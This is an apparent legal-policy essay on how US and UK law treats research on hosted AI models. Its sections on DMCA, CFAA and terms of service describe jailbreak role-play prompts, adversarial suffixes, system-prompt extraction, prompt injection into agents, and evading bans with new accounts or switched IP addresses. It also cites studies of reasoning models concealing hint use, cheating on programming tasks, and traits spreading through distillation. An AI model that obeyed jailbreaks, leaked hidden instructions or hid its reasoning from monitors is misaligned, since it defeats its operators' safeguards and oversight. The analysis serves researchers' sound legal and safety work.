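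American developers are also in an awkward position when they argue for a right in what a model has learned. They face many lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission, and Musk admitted in court that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

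### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies alleged that the companies had collected billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that resellers called "transfer stations" had helped them get around bans on use from China. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

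Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gave away under a licence that permits almost any use. Many of the other models fit the accusation, so these entries don't clear either company, but they suggest that anyone the US government plans to punish for distillation should be able to see the evidence and answer it.

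The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique, but they also advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, which could badly damage research. If a company mistook the medical researcher for a distiller and spoiled one in twenty otherwise correct answers, a true error rate of 7% would appear as almost 12%, and the researcher would publish a false result in good faith. Comparing the answers with those from a second account might reveal the changes, but using several accounts together is itself a sign of distillation.

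The number of exchanges is a poor way to tell the two activities apart. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. The medical researcher sent more than four times that average from one account. False identities and resold accounts are better evidence, because most academics don't need them.

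### Bills in Congress

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, would punish foreign distillers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking website. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031. It was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it.

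As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train other models. A researcher who uses their real name and pays for access could therefore still commit an "attack" by breaching such terms.

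Measuring an error rate falls outside the definition, because the researcher isn't building or improving a model. But the government could infer a training purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, or from their focus on particular capabilities. The medical researcher's 3,000 questions are numerous, systematic and all about medicine. If the same laboratory were also developing a medical model, an official might well wrongly conclude that the questions were meant to train it.

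The penalties would apply only to foreign people and organisations. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the government could freeze their American assets or restrict exports to them. An American academic who trained a small model in breach of a company's terms would not face these penalties, though the company could still enforce the contract. A British academic who did the same could be listed, because the bill's term "entity of concern" covers any foreigner who attempts such an attack, as well as organisations based in or controlled from China, Russia and other designated countries. The bill doesn't define a "United States person", so it is unclear whether the penalties would apply to a foreign doctoral student at an American university.

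The bill contains no exemption for research. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has authorised, doesn't count as an attack, so the company decides which research is lawful. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to basing federal sanctions on private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbours for academic research and legitimate security testing. This narrower offence would still cover most of the conduct the agencies describe, but not that of the British academic who used a real name.

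A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers. Although the standards would be voluntary, the definition could matter to researchers because companies would probably use it to decide which accounts to block.

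### Research that needs outputs in bulk

Safety researchers often need thousands of outputs for purely statistical reasons. With 3,000 answers and an error rate of 7%, the usual margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. If the questions are split equally among ten languages, the margin for each language rises to about 2.9 points, which could hide a real difference between Spanish and Swahili. Achieving the original precision for every language would take 30,000 answers.

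Researchers also train small models on the outputs of large ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, trained a 13-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4's judgements so that other laboratories could grade huge numbers of replies cheaply and consistently. This is distillation, but the resulting model is a grader that nobody would use as a substitute for ChatGPT. Whether training it breaks a ban on building competing models depends on the wording of the terms.

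Distillation can also be the subject of the research. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, and the effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. The finding required distillation, and it matters to any company that trains models on other models' outputs.

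The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every extraction method it lists also has harmless uses. For example, evaluators also ask a strong model to explain in detail how it grades answers, to check whether an automated grader has understood the task. Beck Reed Riden raises a similar problem for lawsuits, where a company that says it used a competitor's outputs only to check its own model may have logs that look just like a distiller's.

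### What hidden reasoning costs researchers

When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning traces. It also said it wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, so it didn't want to train the traces to be polite, and it didn't want users to see them unpolished. This safety concern is a fair reason to keep raw traces out of a consumer product, but it doesn't explain why a researcher who asks for them should get only a summary.

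Full traces can reveal what answers don't. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. In a study published the same year, Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

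An outsider can't reliably repeat the second experiment from summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the researcher can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it. The medical researcher has the same difficulty. If changing a patient's sex changes the advice, the researcher knows that sex affected the answer, but not whether the chatbot had a medical reason, which could be valid for some drugs.

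Outsiders can instead study models that show their full reasoning, and many choose R1 because anyone can download it. Much independent work on reasoning therefore depends on a model that the US agencies say DeepSeek built partly by distilling American ones. The results may not hold for the commercial systems that most patients use.

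## Anti-circumvention and computer-access law

A company that has no legal claim over its model's error rate can still object to how a researcher measured it. Red-teamers write prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, space out their queries to stay under usage limits, and sometimes open a new account after the company has closed the old one. In the United States, section 1201 of the DMCA and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) both penalise getting past certain barriers, but the barriers they cover differ. Returning under a new account after a ban probably doesn't breach section 1201 but could breach the CFAA.

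### What counts as circumvention

Section 1201 protects a technological measure only if it "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, people must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password qualifies because the owner issues it and anyone who enters it gets access. Circumventing a measure means decrypting or descrambling the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

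Section 1201 can protect an access control even if it is weak. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal judge in New York held that the encryption on DVDs qualified even though hackers had already broken it. But blocking one route to a work is not enough if another route is open. The printer company Lexmark tried to use section 1201 against a business whose chips let cheap toner cartridges work in Lexmark's printers. It lost on appeal in 2004 because anyone who bought a printer could read the software straight from the printer's memory.

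A company that wins its case can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a judge counted every prompt as a separate act, a researcher who sent 3,000 jailbreak prompts could in theory owe up to $7.5 million. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and non-profit educational institutions are exempt from them.

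Courts disagree about whether circumvention is illegal when the person doing it does not infringe copyright. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit required a link to infringement. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) and left open whether fair use could be a defence. A researcher with a strong fair use argument could therefore still lose a section 1201 case in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

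### The exceptions for security testing

Section 1201(j), the statute's exception for security testing, lets someone bypass an access control to find, investigate or correct a security flaw, but only with permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The testing must not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the CFAA. Courts also consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the operator's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether the tester handled them in a way that did not help others break the law.

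The permission requirement works fairly well for a home router, because the owner can authorise a test even if the manufacturer, which holds the copyright in the software, objects. A hosted chatbot runs on computers that the company or its suppliers control, so the exception applies only if they agree to the test. The medical researcher has no such agreement, and it would also be hard to classify a chatbot's wrong advice on a paracetamol dose as a security flaw.

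Researchers can also ask for a temporary exemption from the ban on circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that Congress created the exemption process, which runs every three years, as a "fail-safe" to protect lawful uses of copyrighted works. Applicants must show that the ban is harming such uses, or is likely to in the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, gathers evidence, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the rule.

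A temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. It is broader than section 1201(j), but the researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have the operator's permission.

The process is slow and laborious. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, complains that dozens of organisations spent thousands of hours in 2023 and 2024 asking the government to permit activities that were already legal, including security research. NTIA, in its letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), doubted that the process still balanced the interests of copyright owners and lawful users. It noted that a three-year cycle makes it hard to respond to fast-changing technology.

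### The 2024 request for an AI exemption

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted to extend it to "trustworthiness" research, which would also cover discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs. The supporters included the Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne, and academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Opponents included trade associations for film studios, record companies and game publishers. Two organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs worried that the exemption would cover disc players with AI features.

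Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because nearly all the evidence concerned those. She accepted that the research was valuable and that all four fair use factors would favour it if it raised any copyright problem. But in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption. She concluded that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their systems, and that section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the research. The Library of Congress (2024) based its final rule on her recommendations, and the rule took effect on 28 October.

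**New accounts.** Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a typical access control, so hacking one could breach section 1201. But the supporters described researchers who signed up again after a ban with a different credit card and phone number, or borrowed a colleague's account. Most district courts that have considered the point say that using a valid login isn't circumvention, even if the user has no right to it. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a company entered a competitor's online service with a password issued to someone else. The court held that the company had not bypassed the password system, because it used a valid password. Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to new accounts, but added that she did not approve of the conduct.

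**Rate limits.** A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given period. Perlmutter reasoned that a rate limit doesn't control access in the statutory sense, because it requires users to stop doing something, whereas a lock requires them to supply something. Researchers told her that they use "backoff", in which a program waits longer after each error message. She saw this as obeying the limit, and pointed out that OpenAI's documentation includes instructions and sample code for it.

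Switching internet addresses between requests looks more like evasion. Perlmutter relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), where a website had blocked traffic from certain cloud companies and internet providers. The court found that the block did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers. Perlmutter admitted she had little evidence on the technique, so this part of her analysis is a weaker precedent than her view on new accounts.

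A filter checks prompts before they reach the model or outputs before they reach the user. Some filters look for banned words, while others use a second language model to check whether the text breaks the rules. A company can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, or train the model further so that its behaviour matches human values and intentions, which is called alignment training.

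Perlmutter found that none of these safeguards requires a user to apply information or a process to gain access. An almost unlimited variety of prompts receives an answer without a password or other key. The safeguards are also unreliable. She cited a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to fool them. In a separate test of a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia, the safeguards blocked 97–99% of harmful requests but also 2–5% of helpful ones.

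**Jailbreak prompts.** One paper in the evidence described a chatbot that refused a question about malware but answered it inside a role-play. Perlmutter saw no sign that the system processed the role-play differently from any other prompt, or that the prompt disabled anything. The closest example to traditional circumvention was a string of seemingly random text added to the end of a request, but she thought even that might not impair the alignment training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

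Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Researchers had shown that this can weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident when the data is harmless. Perlmutter thought alignment training was unlikely to count as an effective access control if ordinary customers could undo it without meaning to.

Her conclusion about filters is sound partly because nobody owns the copyright in most chatbot outputs under American law. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make malware therefore usually isn't guarding a copyrighted work. If a filter stops the chatbot from reciting a novel, a publisher might argue that a researcher who got past it had circumvented an access control on the book. But the publisher would have to explain how a filter installed by the AI company operates with the publisher's authority.

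The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasons for the refusal "actually good news". That is a fair reading for people who only want to know whether red-teaming breaches section 1201, but it is less comforting for someone locked out of an account, because the Register had no power to make a company restore their access.

### Whether extracting a system prompt is circumvention

The NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about new accounts and rate limits. It said that if opening a new account after a suspension were circumvention, users of any online service could face section 1201 claims. But unlike Perlmutter, the agency thought a researcher would be circumventing a safeguard by using a jailbreak prompt to get a model's system prompt, if the company had installed that safeguard to stop the model from revealing it. The NTIA thought that safeguards on what users can type might also protect a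 system prompt in this way.

Perlmutter replied that jailbreak prompting, as the evidence described it, was unlikely to involve circumvention. But that evidence barely dealt with system prompts. She had considered them mainly as safeguards, whereas the NTIA was considering them as copyrighted works that other safeguards protect. Her best argument, that most prompts get through, is weaker on that question because thousands of ordinary prompts will get an answer about headaches, but very few may get the hidden instructions.

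The NTIA's view also has a difficulty with the statutory definition, under which a measure must require people to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse every request for its system prompt doesn't give anyone a phrase that makes the chatbot reveal it, and the company's engineers read the prompt in their own files. The refusal is therefore more like a block on all users than a control that lets authorised users in, and the NTIA doesn't explain in its letter which authorised process a user would ordinarily follow to gain access. A system that revealed the prompt only to staff who typed a code would fit the definition much better.

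A ruling in a lawsuit against OpenAI gives researchers some support. The publisher Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt, a standard file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should leave alone. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York held that the file didn't effectively control access, comparing it to a keep-off-the-grass sign. An instruction in a system prompt not to reveal the text is also a request, although it is addressed to the model, which usually follows it.

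If the NTIA is right, publishing the method could be riskier than using it. Section 1201's ban on supplying tools covers technology designed mainly for circumvention. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs, or linking to it. A company could argue that a jailbreak prompt that reliably extracts its model's instructions is a similar tool. The word "technology" fits a program that generates thousands of such prompts more naturally than it fits a single English sentence. A researcher can reduce the risk by describing the technique in general terms and sending the exact prompt only to the company.

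The medical researcher is in a safer position, even on the NTIA's view, because the researcher received the apparent system prompt without bypassing a safeguard. No American court has decided the issue for someone who did bypass one. OpenEvidence's DMCA claim against Pathway ended without a ruling.

### The risk of an unneeded exemption

Another reason Perlmutter gave for refusing was that an exemption for research that section 1201 probably doesn't reach could imply that similar activities outside the exemption were illegal. The NTIA's proposed wording covered only good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs", in an environment designed to avoid harm. It would not cover a magazine that compared how well five chatbots planned a holiday. The magazine would otherwise have little reason to think about section 1201, but if the exemption existed, a company's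 lawyers could argue that the government would not have created it if such testing were already lawful.

This is a good argument against exempting new accounts and rate limits, because both agencies thought the law on those was clear enough. It is weaker for system prompts, because the agencies disagreed about them and a researcher who guesses wrong could be liable. An exemption could have covered system prompts while stating that it implied nothing about the other activities. The NTIA wanted either an exemption or an explicit statement that the conduct was outside the statute, and Perlmutter provided that statement on most points.

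Perlmutter also rejected the NTIA's fallback request to interpret the existing security exemption as covering some AI trustworthiness research. The NTIA had argued that a biased or harmful output might qualify as a security flaw. Perlmutter objected that nobody had asked to expand that exemption, and that its requirement of lawful acquisition or permission would exclude most of these researchers anyway. She had "significant reservations" about dropping the requirement for systems on other people's servers. Running a large model costs money, so heavy unauthorised testing could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap access to everyone else.

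Her analysis doesn't bind courts. The rulemaking lets the Librarian grant exemptions, but judges decide what "circumvent" means when a company sues. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not accept an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous. Judges may still find a careful analysis persuasive. A researcher could cite hers, which is more than 20 pages long and comes from the country's chief copyright official, and a company could respond with the NTIA's letter on extraction.

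The evidence is also ageing, because the studies Perlmutter had before her tested systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard, which mostly answered questions. A company that now sells an agent with access to files and payment systems may put real permission checks between the model and those resources. A researcher who defeats one of those checks can't assume that Perlmutter's comments on chatbot filters apply.

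### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office opened the next round of exemptions on 9 June 2026, with petitions due on 24 August. On 28 October, it announced that it had reviewed 43 renewal petitions, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will go through the full process because opponents raised meaningful objections. The good-faith security research exemption appears in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue from October 2027 to October 2030 if the Librarian agrees.

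The Office also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions, along with the medical device petition, into ten proposed classes. Supporters must file their comments and evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents by 22 February 2027, and anyone replying in support by 22 March. The Office's overview gives the subject of only one class, Class 8 on repair, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten covers AI research. If none does, AI researchers will normally have to wait for the round that ends in 2030, unless Congress changes the law first.

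A new petition would need better evidence than the last one, in which Perlmutter found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. The agencies' disagreement suggests where to look for one. Evidence that a team had planned to extract a medical chatbot's instructions, but stopped on legal advice about the NTIA's letter, would be far stronger than a general complaint about account bans.

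### Unauthorised access under the CFAA

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) doesn't depend on copyright, so a company can use it even if nobody owns copyright in the text that a researcher obtained. A first offence of obtaining information through unauthorised access carries up to a year in prison, or up to five in aggravated cases, such as offences committed for financial gain. Companies can also sue, but they must usually show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and responding to the access.

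In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his department forbade him to use it for this purpose. A person breaks this part of the Act by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The Court warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace rules or website terms.

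On this reasoning, the medical researcher's 3,000 questions do not violate the CFAA. The company lets account holders send questions, so asking them for research instead of personal advice is like using the police database for the wrong purpose. The terms of service forbid testing, but that would matter only if a court decided that a written ban alone can make access unauthorized, a question *Van Buren* left open.

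*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is closer to AI research. Two computer scientists wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers feared prosecution. A federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. He said the opposite rule risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it fits well with *Van Buren*. The researchers' plan was also very similar to posing as a worried father to test a chatbot.

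### Returning after a ban

A user faces more legal risk after a company has personally told them to stay away. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a start-up, Power, used Facebook members' accounts, with their permission, to gather their social-media contacts in one place. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop, and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have made Power liable, but that continuing after the letter was access without authorization.

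The NTIA cited *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* when it argued that section 1201 shouldn't apply to opening new accounts, but neither case involved someone the website had banned. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen when he tested whether its image generator would produce near-copies of film images, and he opened two more accounts to finish the work. Perlmutter mentioned this as an example of conduct outside section 1201. Under *Power Ventures*, Midjourney might have had a respectable CFAA claim if it had clearly told him never to return and had suffered the loss the statute requires.

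An automatic suspension may not be as clear, because a notice such as "unusual activity detected" can leave a researcher unsure whether the company has excluded them or only frozen one account. *Power Ventures* also came before *Van Buren*, and a court could now treat a website that lets any stranger register as open to everyone. But the Ninth Circuit still distinguished public pages from password-protected ones when it reconsidered the subject in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), and most chatbot accounts need a password. A banned researcher should therefore ask the company for permission or have an independent team repeat the test, instead of signing up under another name.

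### Prompt injection compared with hacking

Prompt extraction is harder to classify under the CFAA. In SQL injection, hackers break into a database by typing commands into a box meant for a name or a search term. Prosecutors treat this as hacking even though the attacker uses the same web page as everyone else. Prompt injection works similarly because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's words together and can't reliably determine which to follow.

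The comparison helps the company less than it seems to. Unlike a search box, a chat window is meant to receive instructions in ordinary language, and the company knows that the model will try to follow them. The hidden database is also a separate place that visitors have no permission to enter, whereas the company itself put the system prompt in the same stream of text as the user's question. Calling one paragraph of that text an off-limits area of a computer would be a stretch, though no American court has ruled on the point.

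Testing an AI agent that can use tools may break computer-access law. Suppose a medical chatbot can look up appointments, and a researcher gets it to open another patient's file. The researcher has no right to enter the database that holds the file, so the request could be a crime even if it is one polite sentence. A careful tester would ask the company for dummy records or, if the terms allow it, create two accounts and try to reach one from the other.

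### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to promote security or safety. Finding a flaw and demanding money to keep quiet about it does not count as good faith. The definition comes from the DMCA's temporary exemption but omits the requirement that the device be lawfully acquired or that the operator give permission.

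Under another part of the policy, prosecutors won't bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. The examples include lying on a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* wanted to do. This part protects most AI testing, whatever its subject, so a bias researcher with a working account doesn't need to prove that bias is a security flaw.

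The definition of security research matters when a tester breaches the terms of service and also gets past a technical barrier or a ban. The policy treats access as unauthorised once someone has received and understood a clear written demand to stop. A security researcher could still argue for the good-faith protection after such a demand, but a researcher who returned to measure racial bias or wrong medical advice would have to persuade prosecutors that these were security flaws too.

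The department has recognised that gap in copyright law. According to the NTIA, its computer crime section told the Copyright Office in 2024 that the DMCA security exemption might not cover research outside "security" concerns. It asked the Office to consider how best to cover good-faith research into bias and other harmful outputs. The charging policy uses almost the same definition, and the department could have extended it to such research on its own authority.

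Even a broader policy would give defendants no rights they could enforce in court, and a later administration could withdraw it. State prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws and wouldn't have to follow it. It also wouldn't stop a company from suing, which is a more realistic threat to most researchers than prison.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The maximum sentence for the basic offence is two years in prison. The Act has no defence for security research or the public interest, so a tester without permission depends on prosecutors deciding not to bring a case. The Act can apply to someone working in Britain even when the computer is abroad, so a researcher in London who tests a chatbot hosted in Virginia has to consider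 both British and American law.

British courts considered the issue raised in *Van Buren* much earlier. In *DPP v Bignell* (1998), the High Court held that two police officers who obtained car details from a police database for private reasons had not gained unauthorised access. The House of Lords was stricter the next year in a case about an American Express employee who had looked at customer accounts not assigned to her. It held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. A chatbot company could use that ruling to argue that customers have permission to receive medical answers but not the system prompt. The prosecution would still have to prove that a researcher who extracted the prompt knew they lacked permission, which would be easier if the researcher had read an instruction to keep the prompt secret and then tried to extract more of it.

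Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at changing the Act to protect researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. A statutory defence would be more dependable than the American charging policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court and a new minister couldn't withdraw it just by changing policy.

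As Jarvis described it, though, the defence would have the same gap as the American policy. Showing that a chatbot leaks patients' records would count as finding a vulnerability in the usual sense, but getting past a ban to show that it gives women worse advice about heart attacks might not. That would depend on whether Parliament defines "vulnerability" to include harmful behaviour as well as weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

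## Terms of service and bans on publishing results

Even a broad defence to computer crime would not protect a researcher from a claim for breach of contract. Contracts can forbid testing that other laws allow. World Programming, a British software company, bought a low-cost edition of a statistics program from the American firm SAS Institute, studied how it behaved and wrote a rival program that could run the same scripts. It never saw SAS's source code. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a licence can't stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to work out the ideas behind it, and the English courts then rejected most of SAS's claims. SAS also sued in North Carolina, where the court enforced the licence's ban on reverse engineering. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a $79 million judgment against World Programming for breaking the licence and for fraud in obtaining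 it.

The EU rule covers people who have the right to use a copy of a program. Chatbot customers never receive a copy, so a European researcher can't be sure the rule applies.

### What five companies' terms forbid

Each company has several contracts, and the one that applies depends on how the researcher reaches the model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, cover individual ChatGPT accounts, while its business terms cover the API, through which other programs use its models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override both in any conflict. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October, likewise do not cover API customers, who have a separate contract.

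xAI, the maker of Grok, is now called SpaceXSI. Its users must follow SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August. People who use Grok inside the social network X accept X's terms instead. Developers who use Google's models may fall under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, has a copy of Meta's API terms dated 5 August 2026. Meta added an exhibit on hosted platforms in October, as ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Usage Data to improve API* records.

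| Company | Getting past safeguards | Automated collection | Building models from outputs | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned | Banned on consumer accounts | Banned for competing models | No direct ban, but a separate sharing policy applies |
| Anthropic | Banned | Banned without an API key or other permission | Banned for competing products | No direct ban, but users must not expose the company to "reputational harms" |
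| Google | Banned | Possible through the API | Banned for competing models | Restricted for some preview products |
| SpaceXSI | Banned, including "adversarial prompting" | Bots and scraping banned | Banned for competing models | No direct ban, but users may need permission to use outputs |
| Meta | Banned | Possible through the API, within limits | Banned for competing models | Banned if the purpose is to market a competing product |

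SpaceXSI has the broadest ban on testing. It prohibits jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection alongside viruses and spam, and an adversarial prompt can be almost any message written to make a model fail. Only members of an "official Red Team" and people with the company's written consent may circumvent safeguards. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing". Written consent is easier to prove, but researchers can no longer rely on informal encouragement from an employee.

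Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows exceptions for scientific and educational purposes. Google decides when to grant an exception, so a researcher can cite the policy in an appeal but can't treat it as permission. OpenAI requires approval for national-security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it.

All five companies ban reverse engineering, but their wording suits source code and model weights better than system prompts. OpenAI forbids attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, which could include a system prompt. Anthropic forbids reducing its services to "human-readable form", which fits system prompts poorly because they are already written in English. In August, Meta added "harnesses" to the things that users must not reconstruct. A harness is the software that runs a model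 as an agent, and it often contains a system prompt. A researcher who asks an ordinary medical question and receives a system prompt in reply hasn't attempted any of these prohibited acts.

Whether researchers may automate their tests depends largely on the type of account. A researcher who uses a script to send 3,000 questions through ChatGPT's consumer website breaks OpenAI's terms, but is allowed to send the same questions through the API. The results can differ, because an API request doesn't normally include the consumer product's system prompt. Researchers who want to know what patients see on the website may have to type the questions by hand.

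The bans on competing models also affect safety tools. OpenAI's business terms let customers use outputs to build classifiers, which sort data into categories, as long as they don't distribute the classifiers. This exception would not cover releasing a grading model such as HarmBench's to other laboratories. Meta's terms expressly permit customers to use outputs to evaluate their own systems.

Google's preview terms restricted publication the most. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), dated 22 April and since replaced, let customers use unreleased products for testing but barred them from disclosing the output to anyone else without written permission. Google exempted a dozen models on one of its APIs. A customer covered by the ban could apparently publish an error rate but not the transcripts readers would need to check it. Scientists who used Co-Scientist, Google's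 research assistant, needed Google's prior written agreement, which could be an email, to publish work based on it.

Other clauses could restrict publication without mentioning it. Anthropic forbids using its services for conduct that it "reasonably" believes exposes it to any detriment, including harm to its reputation. Read literally, that covers collecting transcripts for a critical article. SpaceXSI's terms say that users own their outputs, as between themselves and the company, but also that they must get permission when using outputs or its brand, as its brand guidelines explain. A journalist who wants to quote Grok can't tell from this whether to ask first. OpenAI has been friendlier. In its sharing policy, it has welcomed research papers about its API without requiring advance notice.

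### How a researcher agrees

OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Meta all treat use of the service as agreement to their terms, but American courts usually require more. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to bind a customer to terms behind a link that the website had never prompted him to open. The court later required a reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that clearly shows agreement. A sign-up page with a box to tick usually meets this test, so the medical researcher is almost certainly bound. SpaceXSI would have a harder time enforcing its terms against someone who used Grok without logging in, where that is possible.

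Terms of service may bind a researcher without binding their university. Meta's terms require anyone using the API for an organisation to confirm that they have authority to bind it, but doctoral students rarely have authority to sign contracts for a university. A student who confirmed this anyway would still have made a personal promise, and perhaps a false statement about their authority.

The terms may also change during a study. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users. SpaceXSI updates the date on the page and treats continued use as acceptance. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms, so a change without notice may not bind existing users. Researchers should save a dated copy of the terms at the start of a study and whenever they receive notice of a change.

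### What the company could recover

A company that sues for breach of contract must normally prove how much the breach cost it. SAS could point to customers who had switched to a rival's product. The medical researcher sells nothing, and answering 3,000 questions would probably cost the company less than $100 in computing. The company could also claim for staff time spent investigating the account, but its largest loss would probably be from patients who leave after reading the error rates.

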